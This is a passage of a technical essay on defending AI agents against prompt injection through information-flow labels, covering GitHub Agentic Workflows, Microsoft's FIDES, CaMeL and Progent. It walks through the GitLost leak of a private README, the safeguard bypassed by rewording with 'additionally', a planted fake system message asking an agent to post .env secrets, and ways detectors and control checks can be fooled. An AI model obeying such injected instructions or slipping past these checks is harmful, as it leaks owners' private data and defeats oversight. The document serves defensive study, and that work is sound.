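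The attacker needed only to open an issue in the organisation's public repository. Noma's researchers wrote one that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation then assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files, which introduce a project, from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the researchers had also asked for a file from a third repository, which had no such file.

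GitHub had safeguards against this kind of request, but they depended on the model's judgement. Levi tried variations until one got through, when adding the word "additionally" led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing.

In the launch formula, the run's instructions have level 3 because the maintainers wrote them. The automation that fired the event would have level 2 or 3 because the organisation set it up. The payload has level 0 because a stranger wrote it, so the run should start at level 0. A role check on the assignment would check the automation's permissions, not the stranger's. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers, so the assignment wasn't essential, but it shows how an organisation's own automation can turn a stranger's text into an event that appears to come from inside the organisation.

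### A leak that breaks no integrity rule

Starting the run at level 0 would not have stopped the leak. Under strict integrity, a level-0 run may do everything that the attack required:

- read the stranger's issue, since 0 ≤ 0,
- read the private README at level 3, since 0 ≤ 3,
- post a comment in the issue's thread, since 0 ≤ 0.

Biba's rules protect the README from the stranger's changes, but they don't restrict who may learn its contents. GitHub's filter has the same limitation. Everything in a private repository ranks as `approved` or `merged`, so raising the minimum level would never hide the README from the agent.

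A confidentiality label would have stopped the leak. Under the rules in GitHub Next's post, a run may read an item only if the run's secrecy tags include all of the item's, and it may write to a place only if the place's secrecy tags include all of the run's. To read the private README, the run needs a tag such as `repo:myorg/private`. With that tag, it could not post to the public thread, which has no secrecy tags. Without the tag, it could post there but could not read the README.

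GitHub Agentic Workflows doesn't yet enforce the secrecy rules, so integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos", according to the post's section on limitations. The software labels private data and tracks where it goes, but doesn't block anything on that basis. GitHub Next gives the example of an agent that reads a private Slack channel and then writes its contents in a public issue, and says future versions should prevent this.

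Integrity filtering can still make such a leak less likely, because strangers can't ask the model for anything if their text never reaches it. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter wouldn't stop someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, because it would still rank their comments as `approved`.

An operator could have prevented GitLost without labels by narrowing `allowed-repos`, the setting that lists the repositories whose content the agent may read. If the workflow's author leaves it out, the agent may read every repository that the run's token can reach. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* mainly blames an over-permissioned workflow, combined with a safeguard that the right wording could bypass. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi likewise traces the danger to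 a mismatch between an agent's permissions and the source of its input. That diagnosis is fair, but some agents need several repositories to do their work, and narrowing the list removes their useful access along with the dangerous access.

### GitHub's response and the October release

Noma disclosed the attack to GitHub first and published it with the company's knowledge, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the researchers said no code change could fix the flaw, and that GitHub had not documented it at the time of publication. Levi argued that the remedies have to come from the design around the model, through isolation, staged review and narrower credentials.

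GitHub released the tool for general use on October 28, 2026, on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that agents still have read-only permissions by default. A separate job scans the changes they propose, and another applies them. A workflow's author can require a person to approve the changes before they are applied. GitHub also added new ways to isolate an agent, including small virtual machines and "enclaves" designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

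The enclaves target the kind of leak GitLost demonstrated. How much an organisation gains from the release depends on its settings. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission, or custom jobs that an author adds. Rojas notes that GitHub has not published figures on how many projects use the tool.

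### Triage agents need a lower minimum

On a public repository, the default settings prevent an agent from helping strangers. A stranger's new issue doesn't start a run, and if a nightly run looks for new issues, the filter removes that one from the list. The maintainers in the triage example would have to let outsiders start runs, lower the minimum integrity level, or both.

GitHub recommends a minimum of `unapproved` for triage, which admits reports from people who have contributed before and excludes those from newcomers to the project. But many useful bug reports come from newcomers. An agent can read their reports through its tools only if the minimum is `none`. GitHub recommends that level for jobs such as spam detection, provided that nobody applies the results without review.

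GitHub's maintenance guide shows how awkward the compromise is. It describes Repo Assist, a ready-made triage workflow, as an agent that sees all incoming content, including content from untrusted users. But it also sets the workflow's minimum integrity level to `unapproved`, which should hide issues from people with no history. Both can be true if each new issue enters through the prompt and the filter applies only to what the agent looks up afterwards. In that case, Repo Assist reads new issues from strangers whatever its minimum level is.

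Repo Assist's protection comes from limits on what it can do. Its author declares a few permitted actions, such as adding a label or posting a comment, and GitHub's software rejects anything else. GitHub calls these actions "safe outputs". Repo Assist is in the same position as Biba's level-0 run, which may read anything and change very little.

Biba's single level controls both reading and writing, whereas GitHub's `min-integrity` controls only reading, and the workflow's author chooses the permitted actions separately. If the author lowers the minimum so that an agent can answer strangers but leaves "open a pull request" on the list of actions, the run can read level-0 text and propose changes to level-3 code. A maintainer's review of the pull request may then be the only safeguard against a stranger's text affecting the main branch. GitHub's guidance warns against such combinations.

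GitHub also lets users cap how often a workflow runs within a set period. GitHub intends this mainly to control costs, but the cap also limits how many times an attacker can try new wordings on an agent that strangers can start.

### What the filter removed from GitHub's own runs

GitHub uses the tool on the tool's own public repository, `github/gh-aw`, where an automated workflow posts reports on what the filter has removed. GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report — 2026-04-01* (2026), posted as discussion 23945, records 439 removals in seven days. (DIFC stands for decentralized information flow control, the security model behind the filter.) Two triage workflows, Auto-Triage Issues with 235 removals and Issue Triage Agent with 80, caused 72% of the total.

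These numbers overstate how much text the filter kept out. The report counts a removal each time a run requests a list that includes a low-level issue, and scheduled runs repeatedly requested the same lists. `list_issues` alone produced 341 of the removals. Two issues, both from outside the project, appeared in nearly every run of some workflows. The period is also shorter than the reported week, because all 439 removals fell on two days, with 174 on March 31 and 265 on April 1.

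An automated workflow wrote the report, and its explanation of the tags seems to be wrong. All 439 removals had the tag for `none`, and 97 of them also had the tag for `unapproved`. The report describes those 97 items as content that somebody had reviewed and rejected. But if higher levels carry the tags of the lower ones, as the comparison of sets requires, past or first-time contributors wrote those 97 items, and people with no standing in the project wrote the other 342. In that case, lowering the minimum to `unapproved`, as GitHub recommends for triage, would have prevented only 22% of the removals.

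The report sensibly suggests approving or closing the two persistent issues. It also suggests automatically approving issues that meet "quality criteria", such as coming from a past contributor. A rule based on the author's standing would have much the same effect as lowering the minimum integrity level. A rule based on the issue's text would be far riskier, because an attacker can write a well-organised bug report.

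The counts vary too much to give a typical rate.

| Period covered | Removals |
|---|---|
| Week to March 19, 2026 | 1,543, of which 1,473 were on March 19 |
| Week to April 1 | 439 |
| April 6 alone | 940 |
| Week to May 13 | 23 |
| Week to May 18 | 33 |

The first peak, in GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report — 2026-03-19* (2026), fell on the day GitHub introduced `min-integrity`. GitHub (2026) compares the 940 removals on April 6 with a usual rate of about 67 a day and singles out a workflow that reports on the organisation's health. By mid-May, only a few workflows still triggered the filter, according to GitHub's *[security-observability] Daily Security Observability Report — 2026-05-13* (2026) and GitHub's *[security-observability] Daily Security Observability Report — 2026-05-18* (2026). The maintainers may have dealt with the outsiders' issues, lowered some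 workflows' minimums or stopped the triage agents from requesting issues they could not read. Any of these changes would reduce the totals, but only the first would mean that the outsiders had received an answer.

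## Lowering an agent's level once it has read untrusted text

GitHub's filter hides many of the bug reports that a triage agent is meant to read. Biba's low-watermark policy instead lets the run read anything, but lowers its integrity level to that of the least trusted text it has read. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) apply a version of this rule to language models. Their system is called FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), and Microsoft released a version for developers in May 2026.

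### How labels combine in a model's context

FIDES gives every message, tool call and tool result a label with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality part marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

Anything a model writes may draw on everything in its context, meaning all the text it has received so far. The harness therefore combines the labels of all that text, an operation called a join. The result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article for developers, gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both messages, the permitted readers of anything it writes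 are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex},

so it may not send Marco a reply on its own. Neither sender is an attacker here, and the rule just prevents an honest mistake.

For integrity, the join is the same as the minimum in Biba's low-watermark rule. *APPA* (2026), which describes a related system, writes it as min(t, t′). Other papers often reverse the order and put untrusted data at the top, because they rank labels by how much each label restricts the use of the data.

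Each tool call inherits the label of the context that produced it. The tool's result gets the join of the call's label, the labels of its arguments, and the labels of any stored data the tool may have read. That stored data is hard to determine for a shell command, which can open files that aren't named in the call. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a shell for agents that monitors a command's inputs as it runs and joins their labels to the agent's own.

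Before the harness carries out a call, a policy engine checks the labels. This is the reference monitor. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- a consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted,
- a call that sends data somewhere may go ahead only if everyone who will receive the data is a permitted reader.

An operator can require both conditions, or can exempt trusted calls from the second. The exemption assumes that somebody probably intended a disclosure if no untrusted text could have influenced it.

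An agent under these rules is subject to self-revocation, as programs were under LOMAC, since it can lose the right to make a payment by reading one stranger's email. It handles this better than most programs because FIDES returns the refusal to the model as a tool result, and the model can try something else.

### Untrusted text in variables

FIDES avoids many of these refusals by keeping untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses the tool calls. When a tool returns data that would lower the context's integrity, the harness stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

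Suppose a user asks an agent to send his three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner calls `read_emails` and receives only the name `#read_emails_0`. It then calls `send_message` with the colleague's name and `#read_emails_0` as the text. The harness swaps in the emails just before sending. An injection in the emails can't have affected the choice of tool or recipient, because the planner never read it. The message is still untrusted, but the operator's policy can allow that while requiring a trusted recipient.

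If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES's `query_llm` tool passes the variable and a question to a second, quarantined model. That model has no tools, so an injection can corrupt its answer but can't make it take actions. The answer goes into another variable. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this pairing of models in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern.

Sometimes the planner itself needs the quarantined model's answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES lets the planner restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no, and the software that generates the quarantined model's output enforces that form. A yes or no gives the email's author control over one bit of information, and a choice among six issue labels gives the issue's author control over log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so neither can carry an instruction. FIDES records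 the form in the answer's label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted free text.

However, the label doesn't show how many yes-or-no answers the planner has read during a run. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so a planner that has read fifty such answers has the same label as one that has read one. A stranger could then have influenced fifty decisions, though only among the outcomes that the planner offered.

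### Security and task completion on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated environments for office software, travel booking, banking and Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads. They paired each user task with every attack task in the same environment. They used an attack whose author knows which tools the agent has, and ran most tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

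Without policy checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attacks. FIDES with its checks off carried out 21, because its planner could still open variables and act on their contents. With checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent.

The figure of zero successful attacks for FIDES comes from a manual recount. AgentDojo's own scoring gave three, all in Slack. The cases that Costa and colleagues discounted across the different agents included calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it allowed because they leaked nothing, and attacks that only changed the agent's wording, for example to recommend a particular place to visit. Excluding these cases is reasonable for a system that protects actions, but a traveller might still object to a manipulated recommendation.

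The researchers also marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack in the test could arrive through a trusted field. An operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. For payments and most other actions, the tested policy checked only the label of the call and ignored its arguments. It therefore allowed untrusted text to supply the account number for a payment, as long as trusted text led the planner to make the payment.

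A fixed set of attacks also can't show how well FIDES would resist an attacker who had studied it. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) make this objection to all systems that enforce rules outside the model. They point to twelve defences inside or around the model, most of which had near-zero attack success rates on fixed tests. Once attackers adapted, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time. Clever wording doesn't change a label, so a rule that compares labels is probably harder to defeat than a detector, but there is still little evidence that it is.

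Agents completed far fewer tasks with the security measures in place. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed when nobody was attacking, with a simple average of the four environments.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary agent, GPT-4o, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
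| FIDES, GPT-4o, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| FIDES, o1, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 60.8 |

Using variables raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 percentage points over an ordinary agent under the same checks. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, the gain was about 16 points. FIDES with o1 still scored about 23 points below an unprotected o1 agent, which averaged about 84%, though Costa and colleagues call the remaining loss modest.

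Part of that loss comes from the models' mistakes. The researchers classified 95% of the office tasks and 90% of the travel tasks as ones where an agent could choose its tool calls without seeing untrusted data. FIDES should be able to complete all of these, but it fell well short even with o1. Costa and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes failed because it confused variable names, made needless calls or didn't use the quarantined model. o1 handled variables better. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

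In banking and Slack, only about 57% of the tasks are of this kind, and FIDES with o1 was already close to that figure. A better model wouldn't help much, because the rules block the rest. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. The tested version also left out the fixed answer forms, which might have allowed some of the blocked tasks.

### The triage agent in Microsoft's Agent Framework

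Microsoft built FIDES into Agent Framework, its developer toolkit, as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates it on a triage agent with the usual four tools. A stranger files an issue about a failed build on a Mac and ends it with a fake system message. The stranger claims in this message that a maintainer has authorised the agent to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and post its contents as a comment.

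In the demonstration, the model reads the issue directly, without variables, and the trick works. The harness updates the run's label after each call.

| Call | Outcome | Run's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Trusted, public |
| `read_issue` on the stranger's issue | Allowed; the result is untrusted and public | Untrusted, public |
| `read_file` on `.env` | Allowed; the result is trusted and private | Untrusted, private |
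| `post_comment` with the file's contents | Refused, because the tool accepts only public data | Untrusted, private |
| `write_file` on any file | Refused, because the tool doesn't accept untrusted input | Untrusted, private |

The confidentiality label does what GitHub's filter could not do against GitLost.

According to the post's description, the framework blocks `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in the run's context, but the post's code sets only a confidentiality limit on that tool. If the model posts a comment right after reading the issue, without reading `.env`, the run is untrusted but still public, so the limit doesn't block the comment. A stranger could therefore have the project's account post a link to malware as the recommended fix.

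Microsoft's documentation describes a list of tools that may run in an untrusted context. Leaving a tool off the list evidently doesn't block it, because in Microsoft's walk-through `read_file` isn't on the list and still runs after the agent has read the issue. The documentation is slightly unclear on this point, since its description could mean that the framework blocks every tool not on the list. A developer who wants to stop such comments should declare that `post_comment` doesn't accept untrusted input, so that a triage agent that has read a stranger's report can't answer it without approval.

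The demonstration is also too strict for a real triage agent, because its `read_file` marks every file as private, including source code that anyone can read on the project's page. An agent that looks up the faulty line to quote it could then not post its reply. A developer can avoid this by marking only files such as `.env` as private.

One of the limits Microsoft lists concerns tools that a developer forgets to label. Its launch post warns that the framework treats their results as trusted and public. The documentation gives the default as untrusted and public, but also describes a rule that gives an unlabelled result the combined label of the tool's inputs. Under that rule, a tool that fetches a web page from a trusted address would return trusted text, whoever wrote the page. Both accounts give public as the default confidentiality, so a forgotten label on `read_file` would let the password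 file through to a comment, and the only safe course is to label every tool.

APPA handles missing labels more carefully. It keeps a list of the sources whose labels are still undecided, alongside the label it has established so far. A later step may assign one of these sources a label, up to a ceiling the developer declared beforehand.

The other important limit is that a single untrusted item lowers the agent's level for the rest of the run. If the triage agent reads a stranger's issue and then a maintainer's request to correct the documentation, it can't make the correction. The framework can turn such refusals into requests for human approval, but this works better when a developer is present than when a run starts unattended at night.

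Using GitHub's own labels can lower an agent's level sooner. According to Microsoft's article, GitHub's tool server can now attach labels to its results, and it marks issues and files from public repositories as untrusted. An agent that relies on those labels becomes untrusted as soon as it opens a public project's own source code, even though maintainers reviewed every line. The integrity filter in GitHub Agentic Workflows is much better suited to deciding when to lower an agent's level, because it ranks merged code highest.

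### When the first message contains the payload

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES with user-written messages in mind. It treats the system prompt and the user's message as trusted and public unless the developer chooses another label. That default is sensible when the user typed the message, but in an event-started run the harness often pastes the event's payload into that message. An issue filed by a stranger would then enter the context as trusted text, and no later check would catch it.

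If the developer labels the payload correctly, the run is untrusted before the model produces any output. The run therefore has no high-integrity phase, and `write_file` is unavailable from the start. The low-watermark rule then gives the same result as launching the run at level 0.

The payload also turns off part of FIDES's protection. In the paper's design, the harness hides a tool result only if it would lower the context's label. Once the context is untrusted, more untrusted text can't lower its integrity, so the planner receives later web pages and comments in full. Agent Framework hides every untrusted tool result by default, but Microsoft describes this setting as acting on tool results, and a payload in the prompt isn't one.

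To start the run at a higher level, the harness has to keep the payload out of the planner's context. It can put the issue's text in a variable before the first call to the model, or pass only the issue's number and let `read_issue` store the text. It has to do the same with the issue's title and a pull request's branch name, because strangers write those too.

Even if the payload is hidden, the stranger still chooses when the run happens and how many runs there are. Hiding the payload removes one term from the launch formula, but the term for whoever fired the event remains at 0. An operator who starts the run at level 3 therefore makes an exception to Biba's invocation rule, as GitHub already does for its dispatcher. The exception is reasonable if the maintainers' instructions are harmless no matter when or how often someone triggers them.

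A high-integrity planner can do a fair amount of triage while the issue's text stays hidden from it. It can have the quarantined model choose one of six labels or write a summary for `post_comment`. It can also read the project's source code without lowering its level.

Hiding the stranger's text from the planner protects the planner's decisions but doesn't make the text trustworthy, so the agent still can't safely use `write_file` for the correction that the stranger suggested. Suppose the quarantined model extracts the new wording into a variable and the planner passes that variable to `write_file`. This is a trusted call with untrusted text. The policy in the AgentDojo tests ignored arguments for most actions, so it would let the stranger's words into the main branch. Costa and colleagues' stricter policy would block the call, and so would Agent Framework as Microsoft describes it, because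 one of the tool's inputs came from an untrusted source. The Biba model would also block it.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

A FIDES planner decides what to do next after each tool result. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system whose planner instead writes the whole plan before any tool runs.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes a design in which a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When a step needs information from an email or a web page, the interpreter queries a quarantined model that has no tools. The interpreter stores each answer with a record of where the data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks these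 records and allows or denies the call.

For the triage agent, the program might be:

```
issue = read_issue(number)
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise the fault in two sentences", issue)
post_comment(number, summary)
```

An injection in the issue can change what `summary` contains, but it can't add a fourth line because the planner finished writing the plan before the issue was read.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools for agents, summarise CaMeL's published results. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and it stopped every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. CaMeL's 77% and FIDES's 61% come from tests with different models and policies, so they don't show which design is better.

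The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which are ways for data to leak through a program's behaviour instead of its output. In the first, data leaks through an indirect dependency. For example, a program might fetch a public web page once for each unpaid bill, and the page's owner could count the visits. In the second, an attacker triggers an error, and whether the program carries on can reveal something about the data it was handling. The paper also discusses a third channel, based on timing, which CaMeL's implementation mitigates. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests borrowing methods from cryptographic software so that running time doesn't depend on confidential data.

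FIDES has a similar weakness. Its formal guarantee covers data the agent passes on, but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls. Costa and colleagues thought a stronger guarantee would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use a tool with publicly visible effects again.

The same gap affects integrity. If a plan posts a fixed warning only when an issue mentions data loss, the stranger who wrote the issue decides whether the warning appears, although he wrote none of it. *SPA* (2026) describes a checker that catches this. It goes through the plan before execution, and every step inside a branch inherits the label of the data that the branch tests, so the warning would be labeled untrusted. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), tracking that ignores such branches is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. A language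 model that writes its own next instruction fits that description.

### The workflow file in place of a user's request

CaMeL's protection depends on writing the plan from a trustworthy request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* lists trust in the initial prompt as one of three gaps in the design, along with manipulated output and side channels. Trust in the prompt is a bigger problem for an event-started run, because no user has asked for anything. If the harness included the issue's text in the planner's prompt, the stranger who wrote it could dictate the plan.

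The workflow file is the obvious replacement because it has level 3 and already describes the job. The planner has to receive the file before the harness fills in any text from the event. The harness may first fill in values that ordinary software can check, such as the issue's number, but everything else from the event should reach the program as labelled data.

CaMeL needs a new plan for each user request because each request is different. A workflow file stays the same from one event to the next, so maintainers could have the planner write the program once, review it like any other code and run it for every new issue. This would avoid repeated planning and keep the planner from introducing an unnoticed mistake into a single run.

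A user's request is usually specific. "Send my last three emails to Priya" states both the action and the recipient. But the author of a workflow file has to write instructions for issues that nobody has seen yet, and an instruction like "deal with new bug reports appropriately" leaves almost everything undecided. The maintainers therefore have to list the possible outcomes in advance, perhaps a label, a summary, a request for the version number and a referral to a maintainer. The quarantined model then chooses among them for each issue. The agent becomes much like a conventional program that uses a language model to read text, which may be enough for triage.

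The stranger still has some influence over the choice. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, credit CaMeL with full protection against injected instructions and forbidden data flows, but not against manipulated judgement. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a higher score to a paper that contains praise for itself. A stranger can likewise describe a bug as critical in every paragraph of a report, and a quarantined model may rate it as critical, which would put the wrong issue at the top of the list even though the plan ran as written.

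### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Costa and colleagues define a task as data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data is. Forwarding three emails is data-independent, and so is summarising them if a quarantined model reads them. "If one of them asks for a meeting, create the calendar event" is data-dependent, because the correct calls depend on the emails' contents.

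A plan can handle some data-dependent tasks by branching. The quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question, and the program continues or stops based on the answer. If it continues, a second query extracts the date and the names. The operator has to accept that a stranger's email can create a calendar event, which most people already accept from their calendar software.

Branches written in advance can't cover tasks where the data itself determines the work. A user might ask an agent to complete whatever is on his to-do list today, and a banking task in AgentDojo asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file. For a triage agent, the hard case is reproducing a bug, because the stranger's report lists commands to run and settings to change that no maintainer could have written beforehand. The agent must then follow an outsider's instructions, which the labels exist to prevent. It can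 do so only where the consequences are small, such as on a machine with no credentials.

Data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and 43 to 44% of its Slack and banking tasks. The benchmark's designers chose this mix, and an operator's own workload could be quite different. Narisetty and colleagues consider these tasks the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can do securely. Existing systems mostly rely on a person to approve the action.

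### Whether a model mixes everything it reads

All these systems assume that a model's output depends on its entire input, though often it doesn't in any useful sense. An agent that has read thirty issues and then answers a question about the twelfth may have drawn nothing from the other twenty-nine, but if a stranger wrote one of those, the systems still treat the answer as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats how labels move through a language model as an open problem, for which the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries all the input's labels.

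Some researchers have tried a more precise approach called permissive propagation. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues in which the harness works out which messages influenced a response, then has the model produce the response again with only those messages in its context. The second response is about as useful as the first and can have a better label.

The second response's label is partly justified, because the model produced the response without the discarded text. However, the harness had access to that text when it chose what to discard, so a stranger's message might still influence the choice. This leaves much less room for an attack than an instruction in the planner's context would.

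RTBAS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, estimates influence either from the model's attention (a measure of which tokens it weighted most heavily) or by asking another model to judge. Costa and colleagues also describe the system, and Narisetty and colleagues put its reported loss of completed tasks at about 2%. Estimating influence this way is convenient, but it makes the label depend on a model's behaviour. An attacker who found wording that steered the agent while appearing to have little influence would get an untrusted action past the monitor.

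*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each source contributed to an output. An operator would then have to decide how much influence a stranger may have on a change to the main branch, even though a short instruction can do great damage.

Triage seldom needs any of this, because an operator can start a separate run for each issue, so that a stranger's report lowers the level of only the run that handles it. APPA does something similar within a single job by keeping a separate label for each branch of the agent's work. Each of the thirty issues then has its own context, and the label on each answer is accurate without anyone having to estimate which text influenced the answer.

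## Restricting what a low-integrity run may do

A run that has read a stranger's issue can still do useful work if the operator limits what it may change. Under Biba's no-write-up rule, a level-0 run may write only to level-0 objects. An agent changes things through tool calls, so the reference monitor must treat each call as a write to an object and compare that object's level with the run's. The operator must therefore assign a level to each tool, and for many tools the level depends on the call's arguments.

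### Levels for tools and their arguments

`read_issue` and `read_file` change nothing, so no-write-up lets the triage agent use them. `write_file` changes whichever file its path names, which might be documentation on the main branch, at level 3, or a scratch file at level 0 that disappears with the runner, so the tool can't have a single level. If a call changes several objects, the run's level must be at least as high as the highest of theirs. It must also be at least as high as the level of any program the change starts, because starting another program is an invocation.

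| Call | What it changes | Level the run needs |
|---|---|---|
| `post_comment` in the stranger's thread | The thread | 0 |
| `post_comment` in a thread locked to maintainers | The thread | 2 |
| Apply a label from a harmless list | How maintainers sort the issue | 0, if the operator accepts some wrong labels |
| Apply a label that starts a deployment | The live service | 3 |
| Open a pull request that a person must merge | A separate branch | 0 |
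| Open a pull request that merges automatically | The main branch | 3 |
| Run a shell command | Anything the machine and its credentials can reach | The highest level within reach |
| Send a message to another service | Whatever the service does in response | The service's level |

A stranger can't label an issue on GitHub, so people reasonably assume that somebody with standing in the project applied the label. This puts applying a label at level 2, so a triage agent that has read a stranger's report may not apply any. The operator can make an exception for a few labels that only help maintainers sort their work, but labels that other software acts on have to stay at level 2. These might include the approval label that raises an issue's level in GitHub's integrity filter. An agent allowed to apply that label could approve the issue that had hijacked it.

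A low-integrity run can be allowed to open pull requests because the main branch changes only when a maintainer merges one. But the project's automated tests may run the proposed code before anyone has reviewed it. Because an agent's branch is usually in the project's own repository, those tests may also have access to stronger credentials than they would for an outsider's fork.

The operator can't tell from a shell command's text which objects it will affect, since `make test`, for example, runs whatever the project's files specify. It is easier to lower the integrity level of everything the shell can reach. On a temporary machine with a read-only token and no secrets, even a hostile command can change only level-0 objects. GitHub comes close to this by running the agent in a container and sending its web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains.

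Messages to other services are safer if the maintainers choose the destination. In GitHub's connection to Linear, a task tracker, the workflow's configuration specifies which issue to comment on, and the agent supplies only the text.

### How a safe output becomes an action

GitHub Agentic Workflows restrict writing through "safe outputs", the short list of actions that a workflow's author permits. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes how the system handles them, which works as follows for a triage agent that may post one comment and choose among six labels.

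1. The agent runs with a read-only token. When the model calls `add_comment` or `add_labels`, a small server checks the format of the request and adds it to a file. The server has no access to GitHub's API, so nothing on the site changes yet.
2. When the agent finishes, the workflow saves the file as an artifact, a stored file that one job can pass to another.
3. A detection job gives the requests, any code changes and the workflow's prompt to a model, which looks for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
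4. If the model finds nothing, separate jobs with write access take over. They check the number of requests, the labels and the targets, clean the text and then call GitHub. A job that posts comments can write to issues but not to code.

Ordinary software makes every decision except the one in step 3. GitHub's *Threat Detection* says that the detection job uses the same AI engine as the workflow unless the author chooses another. The detection job reads text that a stranger may have influenced, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that a model that screens for injections can itself be injected. The damage is limited because the detector can only block requests, so an attacker who fools it still faces the fixed checks in step 4.

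False alarms may cause more trouble. If the detector reports any threat, or the detection job fails, GitHub blocks all the run's outputs. A stranger who puts obviously malicious text in one issue might therefore stop a nightly run from answering thirty other issues. Starting a separate run for each issue avoids this.

The most useful fixed check is on the target. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a comment goes by default to the issue that triggered the run. The specification requires the system to take that issue's number from the event, so a hijacked model can't redirect the comment to another thread. The writing job has the same role here as a broker in Windows.

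Most default limits on quantity are low. A run may post one comment, open one issue and open one pull request. It may make up to five labelling calls, with up to ten labels each. If an author enables closing pull requests, the default limit is ten.

### Settings that weaken the limits

An author can loosen these checks without giving the agent a write token.

| Setting | What a hijacked run could do |
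|---|---|
| `target: "*"` | Choose which issue or pull request to act on |
| No list of allowed labels | Apply any label that exists in the repository |
| No list of allowed review types | Approve a pull request |
| `approve-workflow-run` | Release a workflow run that is waiting for approval |
| `merge-pull-request`, or automatic merging | Change the main branch, if the project's other rules permit it |
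| `dispatch-workflow` | Start another workflow and supply its inputs |
| A custom output job | Whatever the author's code does with the agent's text |
| `threat-detection: false` | Skip the model's check |

Authors can also restrict an action to issues whose titles start with a prefix such as "[bot]". GitHub presents this as a way to confine agents to issues marked for automation, but on a public repository anyone can add the prefix to a title. Requiring a label is much safer because strangers can't apply labels.

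The same list of safe outputs applies whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote the issue. A workflow author who wants maintainers' requests to produce code changes but strangers' reports to produce only comments needs two workflows with different lists and a reliable check on who can start each.

### Progent's rules for individual calls

A workflow's list of safe outputs stays the same from one run to the next. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that writes a new policy for each task. Every rule allows or forbids one tool, subject to conditions on its arguments. For a run that handles issue 482, the policy might be, in simplified notation:

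```
allow read_issue    when issue = 482
allow read_file     for any path
allow post_comment  when issue = 482
```

Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. Here it would block `write_file` and return an error message so the agent can try something else.

A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It can also propose changes during the run. It first decides whether the latest call might justify a change, without seeing the call's result. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy. The result may contain an injection, so Progent compares the draft with the current policy using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts the new policy P′ automatically only if

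A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

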